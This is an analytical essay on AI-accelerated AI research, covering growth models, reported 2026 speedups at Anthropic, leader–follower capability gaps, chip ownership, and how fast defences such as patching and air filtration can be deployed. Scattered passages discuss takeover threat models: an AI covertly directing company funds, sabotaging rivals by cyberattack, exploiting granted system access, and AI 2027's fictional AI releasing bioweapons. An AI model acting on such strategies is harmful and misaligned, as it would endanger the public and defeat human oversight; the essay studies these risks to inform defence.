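Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI developers, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. In their baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent a speedup. Their alternative model accounts for the growing amount of computing needed for experiments at the scale of the leading systems. It gives a σ of about zero, which would mean that more labour alone achieves very little.

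The two models differ over how much research extra chips make possible. If a developer has ten times as many chips but each useful experiment needs ten times as much computing, it can run no more experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research computing and could not establish which model is right. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

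Eth and Davidson had already considered the objection, as well as the problem that training a new model from scratch takes months, and thought there were possible ways around both. The same algorithmic progress that makes AI labour more plentiful has historically reduced the computing needed for training runs and experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that researchers could learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments, choose approaches that need less computing, or make some discoveries without experiments.

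Experiments that need less computing would help even if σ were zero. If doubling software efficiency halves the computing an experiment needs, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many, and the number of experiments grows along with AI labour. This fails if the only informative experiments use as much computing as the leading models. A developer that doubled its efficiency would then run the same number of tests at a larger scale. Whether a speedup is possible on fixed chips may therefore depend on how well small experiments predict large ones, which AI companies could measure now.

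If a fixed supply of chips does hold research back, money may eventually relieve the shortage. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the research loop with an economic one, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Together, the two loops could accelerate growth even if software research could not do so alone, but much more slowly, because factories and data centres take time to build.

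### What AI companies reported in 2026

Most of the evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, and most of it is self-reported. In September 2026, the company said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research went, because having Claude take over work that wasn't causing delays wouldn't make the next model arrive any sooner.

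Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Its public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said a true figure above two was plausible.

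The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed researchers and studied data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The calculation behind this gives 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

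That interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the change look larger than it was.

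METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and its fully autonomous work contributed less. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding.

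Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but thinks that publishing the details would give rivals a roadmap. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses the redactions alongside Anthropic's plan to go public that month at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to progress quickly, though Anthropic's public statement in August had erred on the low side.

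### Whether the extra speed came from software

Even if METR's estimate is right, it does not show what would happen if the amount of computing power were fixed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but training compute kept growing, and developers also use compute to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

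He illustrates the point with Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. A company that doubles both its research labour and its research computing progresses twice as fast. If it doubles only the labour, it progresses about 46% faster, and it would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double its speed on fixed chips. The staff's twelvefold estimate would imply nearly four times the speed on fixed chips. METR found about half that, which is another reason to think that the poll estimates are too high or that something besides chips is slowing the work.

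*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions other sceptics who similarly observe that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that an acceleration is under way at all, and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His essay came out before METR's report, which had data on models that nobody outside Anthropic had seen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* takes METR's findings as a sign that little time is left, but says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace.

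Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback could sustain itself without more chips or people. They assume that *r* is 1 and use the historical relation between computing and scores on Epoch AI's index. On these assumptions, progress accelerates by itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%. At that threshold, effort would double every five points, or roughly every four months at the index's recent pace.

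To estimate the actual figure, the researchers looked at the sixteen-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them four times as productive by the end of roughly that period. The researchers think this is very likely too high, but even if it were right, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. They conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but was getting stronger, because recent gains in capability seem to have helped research more than earlier ones.

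The conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If the tenfold estimate of yearly software progress is right and *r* is about 2.1, the threshold falls from 15% to 7%, and 9% is already above it. If *r* is 0.8, the threshold rises to about 18%. Two reasonable readings of the same literature therefore lead to opposite answers, so the calculation is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for establishing whether they have passed the threshold.

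Anthropic said in a stock-market filing, quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Neither judgement implies that AI is improving itself without human involvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

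### How large a speedup people expect

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that runaway self-improvement requires implausible assumptions about growth, because good ideas become harder to find and a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues supports his point about ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI would become central to its own development, but that each additional agent would add more repetition and waste, so progress would look closer to linear than exponential.

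These arguments are stronger against endless acceleration than against a short burst. When AI first takes over all the research, research labour may increase many times over, and progress can be much faster than before for a while even if *r* is below 1. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a forecasting model that produces 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, even though *r* is only 0.7 and the number of chips never grows.

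The simple growth model gives a similar result. Suppose software had been doubling every eight months, and automation makes the next doubling take one month. If *r* is 0.7 and λ is 1, each later doubling takes about a third longer than the last. Software then doubles five times in about ten months, instead of the more than three years it would have taken at the old pace. The burst of faster progress is largely over by the end of the second year. An initial eightfold speedup is a generous assumption if experiments are scarce, and a smaller speedup would produce a smaller burst.

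Forecasts made before the 2026 evidence were fairly cautious. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

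William MacAskill's best guess is that AI will compress three to five years of progress into one, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance of much larger speedups. A speedup of three to five years could happen with *r* below 1. With a fixed stock of computers, a much larger one would probably need *r* to stay above 1 through many doublings. The compute needed per experiment would also have to fall nearly as fast as the supply of AI labour grew, unless labour could largely replace experiments.

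## Whether a leader that speeds up can escape its rivals

A software-driven speedup threatens the crowded-world argument only if it widens the capability gap between the leader and its rivals. If every company speeds up together, the world can stay just as crowded while everything happens faster. The growth model of AI research shows when the gap would widen.

### Two companies on the same path

Suppose two companies have the same number of chips and AI does all their research. The follower passes through the same stages as the leader, at the same speed, *L* months later. In the model, each company's software level *S* grows at a rate proportional to *S*^*k*, and doubling *S* doubles the AI labour its chips supply. A tenfold gap in *S* therefore gives the leader ten times as much AI labour from its chips as the follower gets.

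If *k* is zero, software grows exponentially and the gap never changes. If *k* is negative, the gap shrinks towards 1. If *k* is −1, for example, software improves by the same amount every month, so a fixed delay matters less and less. If the first doubling takes four months and the follower is four months behind, the gap is 2 after four months, 1.33 after a year and 1.07 after five years.

If *k* is positive, the growth equation has the solution

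*S*(*t*) ∝ (*T* − *t*)^(−1/*k*),

where *T* is the date at which the model implies infinitely good software. The follower is now where the leader was *L* months ago, so its level is proportional to (*T* − *t* + *L*)^(−1/*k*). Dividing the first by the second gives

leader / follower = ((*T* − *t* + *L*) / (*T* − *t*))^(1/*k*).

As *T* approaches, the denominator shrinks to zero while the numerator shrinks only to *L*, so the ratio grows without limit. The lead in calendar time stays at *L*, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. The table uses *k* = 0.5, the accelerating case from the earlier model.

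| Months before *T* | Gap with a four-month lead | Gap with a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 25 | 4 |

In this model, a shorter lead delays the danger but does not remove it. If the required margin is 20, a leader four months ahead passes it about five weeks before *T*, and a leader one month ahead passes it nine days before.

### A window instead of a permanent lead

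Real software can't become infinitely good. The leader is far ahead for a time, but it stops improving once it reaches the limit, and a follower on the same path catches up *L* months later.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how far software can improve. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, the follower is four months behind, and progress stops abruptly at the limit. If the limit is a 1,000-fold improvement, the gap peaks at about 105 and stays above 20 for just over three months. If the limit is 100-fold, the gap peaks at about 15. The peak is lower still if progress slows gradually near the limit, which seems more realistic.

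Nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example in which the cost of training a GPT-4-level model has been halving every year and AI suddenly makes research a hundred times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it levelled off. It would fall by a factor of 32 to 1,024 in 18 to 37 days. A rival three months behind would not have begun its own speedup when the leader finished, but about three months later it would have equally good software.

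A leader's options in those months depend on how quickly it can turn better software into a lasting advantage. An appendix to Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a company that briefly has a monopoly on the best AI and tries to build more factories, robots and other physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company acquires $1 trillion and has nine months left, its capital has to double every month to reach $512 trillion.

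Davidson originally thought this plan was unlikely to work, because he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI reached human level. He later wrote that the AI produced by a software explosion was a better comparison than human-level AI, which made the plan more plausible. But in a three-month window, even monthly doubling would turn the leader's $1 trillion into $8 trillion, which is 2% of what the rest of the world has. With one doubling a year, the leader would end with $1.2 trillion.

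A leader with a few months' advantage can't outproduce the rest of the world unless machines reproduce extraordinarily fast. It has a better chance of keeping its rivals from catching up. Davidson suggests that a company might buy most of the available chips, lobby for rules that favour it or sabotage its rivals' projects with cyberattacks. These tactics could turn a temporary software lead into a lasting one. An AI planning a takeover could use them too if it could direct the company's money or act without the company noticing.

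### When the follower can copy

In the model, a follower takes the same path as the leader and has to rediscover everything for itself. Real followers can copy, so they are faster than that. The lead time would grow only if the follower were worse off than the leader was at the same stage, for example because it had fewer chips or because other companies had stopped publishing research that the leader once used.

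Rivals can often copy a leader's advances easily at present. Davidson notes that OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of its performance against the computing it used to answer, made it much easier to build similar systems. When a company sells access to a model, rivals can also train their own models on its outputs.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, argues that research ideas are much harder to guard than a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He assumes a leading model takes up about two terabytes on data-centre servers, whereas ten kilobytes of text could hold a month's most important secrets. Around a thousand employees at the leading American company had broad access to such ideas, and many could probably reproduce them from memory after moving to a rival. RAND, a policy research organisation, also notes that these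 ideas are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's heads.

The same forecast suggests that secrecy will improve as AI takes over the research. Dean expects the number of people with privileged access to rise to about 2,000 in 2026, then fall to 200 and then 100 by the end of 2027. Based partly on a comparison with the atomic bomb project, he guesses that up to 1% of them might be passing secrets to a foreign government. At that rate, there would be 20 spies among 2,000 people but one among 100. He still expects that keeping secrets from the most capable states will not be possible until 2028 and will require a good deal of government help.

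Kokotajlo recalls that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. He thinks AI projects leak much less than whole economies, however, and expects the leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff.

Followers also have to copy faster and faster to stop the gap from growing. In the accelerating case above, the gap depends on the lead as a fraction of the time left before *T*. A four-month lead with twelve months left gives a gap of 1.8. To keep the gap at 1.8 with one month left, followers would have to cut the lead to about ten days. If hiring away researchers and repeating their work always takes two months, copying limits the lead to two months, but the gap still grows as *T* approaches.

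A follower would benefit more from using the leader's AI than from learning about it. One month before *T*, with a four-month lead, the leader's model does 25 times as much research per chip as the follower's, so running it on the follower's chips would multiply the follower's research labour by the same factor. A year earlier, the ratio was 1.8, and refusing to share the model would have made little difference. A leader that keeps its best research model to itself therefore withholds the most help when progress is fastest, but it also gives up the money customers would have paid to use it.

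A follower could get the leader's model by stealing its weights. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies copy the leading American model in under two hours. But the definition of unilateral takeover counts all copies of a model as one system, including stolen ones. If that system tries to take over, a second company running it adds no independent defender. Stolen weights help the crowded-world argument only if the thief uses them to build different systems, or if the stolen copies behave differently enough under new owners to act as independent defenders.

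### When the follower has fewer chips

A follower with fewer chips falls behind even if it has the same software. In the model, half as many chips supply half as much research labour. If λ is 1, so that research speed is proportional to labour, the follower takes twice as long over every step. If *k* is 0.5 and the leader's first doubling takes four months, the leader reaches *T* in 13.7 months and the follower in 27.3. If the follower also starts four months late, it finishes nearly eighteen months after the leader.

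A leader with more chips than its rivals widens its lead in software even without acceleration. If *k* is zero and the leader's software doubles every four months, software at a company with half as many chips doubles every eight, so the gap grows eightfold every two years. The gap stays bounded only if *k* is negative, settling at a factor of 2 when *k* is −1.

Stealing the weights once doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. If the follower steals the leader's software twelve months before *T* but has half as many chips, it still finishes twelve months after the leader. To keep up, it would have to steal repeatedly or acquire more chips.

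The outcome is different if progress is compute-bound, because extra AI labour can't replace experiments and so adds little. A small lead in software therefore can't compound. Rivals with a comparable share of chips can run as many experiments and keep pace if they can learn from published work and have reasonably good researchers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If two companies' stocks of chips grow at that rate, a company four months behind has nearly three-quarters as many as the leader. A compute bottleneck supports the crowded-world argument only while no company has far more chips than the rest.

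### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. The table's last column compares these figures with the total operating worldwide, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates at roughly 16 million.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval | Share of world total |
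|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind were too close for Epoch AI to be sure which had more compute. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much as OpenAI, and even SpaceXAI had over a third. These shares are close enough for several companies to stay in the race if compute limits progress, but if software drives it, a company with a third of the leader's chips would quickly fall behind.

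The five together used less than half of the world's AI computing, so a leader could try to buy or rent much of the rest. OpenAI's stock of computing roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. A company that started with 11% of the total and kept growing that much faster than the world would need about five years to reach half, which is far too slow for a window of a few months.

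Renting chips from a rival is quicker. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That was about half of the computing SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, though SpaceXAI was planning a much larger expansion of its other site. A leader could also move chips from serving customers to research. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and running its products. It could have roughly doubled its research computing by shutting down those products, but it would have lost most of its revenue.

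Most developers don't own their chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's share alone at about a quarter. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and from Google, which is also one of its main rivals. A leader in this position that tried to escape its rivals by speeding up would need some of them to keep supplying it, or would have to prevent them from cutting it off.

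Computing is divided much less evenly between countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. All of China would then have had about two million, slightly more than OpenAI alone. Chinese companies may have had the use of considerably more, because the smuggling estimate leaves out chips they rent abroad.

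China is unlikely to close this gap soon by making its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The best Chinese open-weight models have recently trailed the American leaders by months rather than years. Their developers have few chips, so they have probably relied heavily on efficient methods and on copying. That is encouraging evidence that copying works now, but it also means that they could fall much further behind if the American companies became better at keeping secrets.

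### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson's main question in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* is whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without attacking anyone. The mechanism resembles the research loop, with the whole economy in place of software. Once AI and robots can do every kind of work, a country can spend its output on more workers, which produce more output. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges. He describes accelerating growth with the equation

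*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *gY*₀*t*),

where *Y* is a country's output, *Y*₀ is its starting output and *g* is a constant. A country that starts larger grows faster, so it can pull away without having started earlier. Suppose one bloc has 60% of world output, the rest have 40%, and the two don't trade. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the rest have grown 2.5-fold, and the larger bloc has 86% of the total. When it has grown a hundredfold, the rest haven't quite tripled, and it has 98%.

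The United States produces about a quarter of world output and would need half. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a comparable gain from AI could raise the US share to about 70%. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden end to trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines it cutting everyone's output to a third, which would leave the largest economy just as far ahead in relative terms. If output later doubled every year or faster, the loss might soon look small. The leading country could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

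He considers copying a much more serious obstacle. American companies would compete to sell AI and machines abroad, and the government would have to block many of those sales even though they made the country richer. He thinks this might happen if an American-led bloc extended its limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to run the government. An AI could block trade in the same way, but only after it had gained that much control over a government, and by then it would already have won the hardest part of the contest.

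Allies might also hesitate to join such a bloc. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop a bloc united by ideology. A single country's government could also prevent its own regions from breaking away.

In the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo went much further. He thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, in the intelligence explosion could easily outgrow the rest of the world, as long as other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo.

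As with software, physical limits would eventually let rivals catch up. Davidson suggests a country might prevent this by claiming most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

### The leader's margin in *AI 2027*

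*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI computing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the two or three largest developers will each have 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing by the end of 2027. China can then compete with a single American company if it pools its chips in one national project, as it begins to do in the story.

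The scenario measures progress by how much AI speeds up algorithmic research. OpenBrain's models raise the pace to 1.5 times the old one in early 2026, about 3 times in January 2027 and 4 times in March. At 1.5 times, a six-month lead equals nine months of research at the old pace, and at 4 times it equals two years. By March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed, but progress is only four times as fast because experiments and other parts of the research still limit it.

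OpenBrain decides not to release its model Agent-2 in January, and plans to keep the next one in-house too. China steals Agent-2 in February, which removes much of OpenBrain's lead in software but not its lead in chips. Within weeks, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped OpenBrain produce Agent-3, so the stolen model is out of date. By December, according to Dean, OpenBrain's best model can speed up AI research 1,000-fold. At that pace, a one-day lead would equal nearly three years of research at the old speed, if there were three years' worth of improvements left to find.

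These are guesses, and the scenario's writers thought events in 2027 could easily run five times slower or faster than in the story. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* imagines a more crowded race, in which OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors when it begins using Agent-2. With *k* at 0.5, one month before *T*, shortening the lead from four months to one would by itself reduce the gap from 25 to 4.

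## How long it takes to harden the world against stronger AI

Weaker AI systems protect people only after somebody has turned them into working defences. Even a takeoff without jumps could outrun the defenders if AI improved faster than hospitals, power companies and governments could change the equipment and rules they rely on. Four delays lie between a new AI ability and a better-defended world:

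- The research delay lasts until the ability exists, for example until some AI can reliably write repairs for a certain kind of software flaw.
- The product delay lasts until a company builds a tool that uses the ability, such as a repair service for hospital software.
- The deployment delay lasts until hospitals have installed the tool.
- The institutional delay lasts until law and habit have changed, so that regulators accept repairs written by AI and staff don't switch the tool off.

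AI can shorten the research and product delays most, because they consist largely of thinking and coding. It can shorten deployment a lot if installation means downloading an update, but much less if it means sending an engineer to every electricity substation. The institutional delay depends on people's decisions, so even if an AI could draft a new law in a minute, a parliament would still have to debate it. Some of this work can overlap, since a regulator can write rules for a tool before it is finished.

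In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the decision to use those products and their spread through society. They argue that each has its own speed limit.

### Speeding up only part of the work

Suppose a fix takes two months of research and coding, then four months of testing, approval and installation. If AI makes only the research and coding ten times faster, the fix takes 4.2 months instead of six. But if AI progress is also ten times faster, those 4.2 months bring as much progress as 42 months did at the old pace. Attackers would then gain seven times as much AI progress as before while defenders complete a fix.

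More generally, let *A* be the time for research and coding, *B* the time for everything else, and *s* the factor by which both research and AI progress speed up. The AI progress during one fix, in months at the old pace, is

*s* × (*A*/*s* + *B*) = *A* + *sB*.

As *s* grows, *B* contributes more and *A* contributes the same amount. Even if AI did the research and coding instantly, the figure would only fall from 42 months to 40. To reduce it much further, defenders need faster testing, approval and installation. In the table, AI progress runs at the old pace in the top row and ten times faster in the others.

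| What gets faster for defenders | Time per fix | AI progress during the fix, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 6 |
| Research and coding, tenfold | 4.2 months | 42 |
| Research and coding tenfold, the rest twofold | 2.2 months | 22 |
| Everything, tenfold | 18 days | 6 |

If capability doubled every four months at the old pace, six months of progress at that pace would make the leader about 2.8 times as capable, and 42 months of it would make the leader about 1,450 times as capable.

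A fix can still be useful after this delay, because a repaired flaw stays repaired however capable the attacker becomes. Defenders can also work on many fixes at once, so the delay does not limit how many they complete. Some measures work against attackers of almost any ability. For example, a dam's operator can disconnect its controls from the internet years before a dangerous AI exists, because doing so requires no new research.

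### How quickly organisations repair known flaws

The best recent figures on repair times come from the annual Data Breach Investigations Report by the American telecoms company Verizon. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the 13,000 organisations in the latest edition had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those already being exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably leaves out the flaws that organisations never finished fixing.

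The number of flaws grew faster than the capacity to repair them. *Security Stagflation*, an article from the Center for Internet Security, reports that critical flaws at the median organisation rose by about 50% in a year. An organisation that fixed 38% of 100 flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next would have fixed 38 flaws and then 39. The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion repair records, and Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes defenders as working harder than ever but still losing ground.

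Organisations did better with the routers and remote-access devices that connect company networks to the internet. Still, they fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in these devices during the year, according to SecurityWeek's report on the previous year's edition.

Attackers have taken advantage of the backlog. They got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% in the previous edition of Verizon's report, and by using stolen passwords in 13%, down from 22%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, says in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) that attackers can now compromise systems within hours, where they once needed months. Typical attackers are probably slower, but the quick ones have about six weeks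 before the median fix is complete.

AI probably did not cause the slowdown in repairs, because the data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, according to Help Net Security. But AI that finds many more flaws could make the backlog worse. Attackers were already using the flaws on the government list, and such flaws usually have a repair or workaround, so most of the remaining delay is in deployment. Someone has to find every affected machine, check that the update won't break anything and choose a time to restart each machine.

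AI agents could do much of this work if organisations gave them enough access. But a hospital that let the leading model update all its machines would also give that model control of them, which would be a poor defence if that model were the one trying to take over. A weaker model from another company might work more slowly but would be safer in this respect.

Equipment can take far longer to replace than software takes to update. Suppose a hospital keeps each scanner for fifteen years and replaces the same number every year. If manufacturers start selling a more secure design today, half of the hospital's scanners will still have the old design in seven and a half years. The hospital could replace them all at once, but it would need the money, and manufacturers would need the capacity to supply every hospital doing the same.

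### Slow adoption also slows defence

Businesses are adopting AI much more slowly than AI is improving. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed the trend in August 2026. The share of American firms using AI, measured by the same US Census question, rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031. If it follows the S-shaped curve common in the spread of new technologies, it will get there around the end of 2029.

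Adoption figures also include people who use AI very little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it.

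Some delays exist for good reasons. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis, so the tests were too easy. A hospital that skipped testing to install a defensive AI sooner might end up with one that doesn't work.

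Slow adoption limits what a hostile AI can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will give AI important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones. If they are right, the leader will find few armies or power grids already under AI control, which would obstruct a takeover that depended on people handing power over to AI.

Slow adoption would obstruct an AI much less if it could break into systems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They were writing about people misusing AI, but the point also holds for an AI acting for itself. An attacker can start with one working system, while defenders have to get tools into thousands of schools, hospitals and small government agencies, many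 of which are poorly protected today. Slow adoption could therefore delay the defence considerably without delaying the attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about adaptation. Teenagers brought down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet, but better browsers, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws eventually restored the balance between attackers and defenders. This shows that defenders can recover from a bad period. It is weaker evidence about AI takeover, because those defenders could rebuild after an attack and use what they had learned, which would not be possible after a successful takeover.

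### Filters, lamps and disease monitoring

Much of the delay can be physical, as in biological defence. In *AI 2027*'s "race" ending, the leading AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030. They infect almost everyone before the AI triggers them with a chemical spray. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes defences that would make such an attack much harder. He suggests filtering the air in buildings, treating it with germ-killing ultraviolet light and continuously monitoring for new pathogens. Standard PCR tests can't do this monitoring because they only find genetic sequences that scientists already know.

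A disease's basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If defences push the number below 1, an outbreak dies out. Buterin thinks cleaner air might reduce transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and simple ways of strengthening the airways' immune defences 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce it 18-fold, within his overall estimate of 10- to 20-fold. He expects a reduction of that size to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. Measles's R0 is usually estimated at 12 to 18, so an 18-fold reduction would be just about enough, but a tenfold reduction would not.

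Coverage matters as much as the quality of the equipment. Suppose an airborne disease has an R0 of 15. With Buterin's full 18-fold reduction, each case would cause about 0.8 new cases. But if the filters and lamps covered only the places where 70% of transmission happens, their fourfold reduction would fall to about twofold. Each case would cause about 1.6 new cases, and the disease would keep spreading.

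As a rough illustration, suppose a country has ten million shared rooms, such as classrooms and hospital wards, and each costs $1,000 to equip, for a total of $10 billion. Once factories have made the equipment, 20,000 technicians who each finish two rooms a day would need 250 working days, or about a year, to install it. Installation would still take that long if an AI designed a better lamp in an afternoon, though enough robots might shorten it.

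But air filters work against airborne pathogens that nobody has designed yet, so a country could install them now. They would reduce ordinary infections even if no AI ever attacked.

### Would defences improve as quickly as the attacker?

Buterin's main complaint about *AI 2027* is that the leader's powers grow enormously while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. He accepts that many of these measures look unrealistic on a short timescale in today's world, but argues that the world in the scenario is far more capable.

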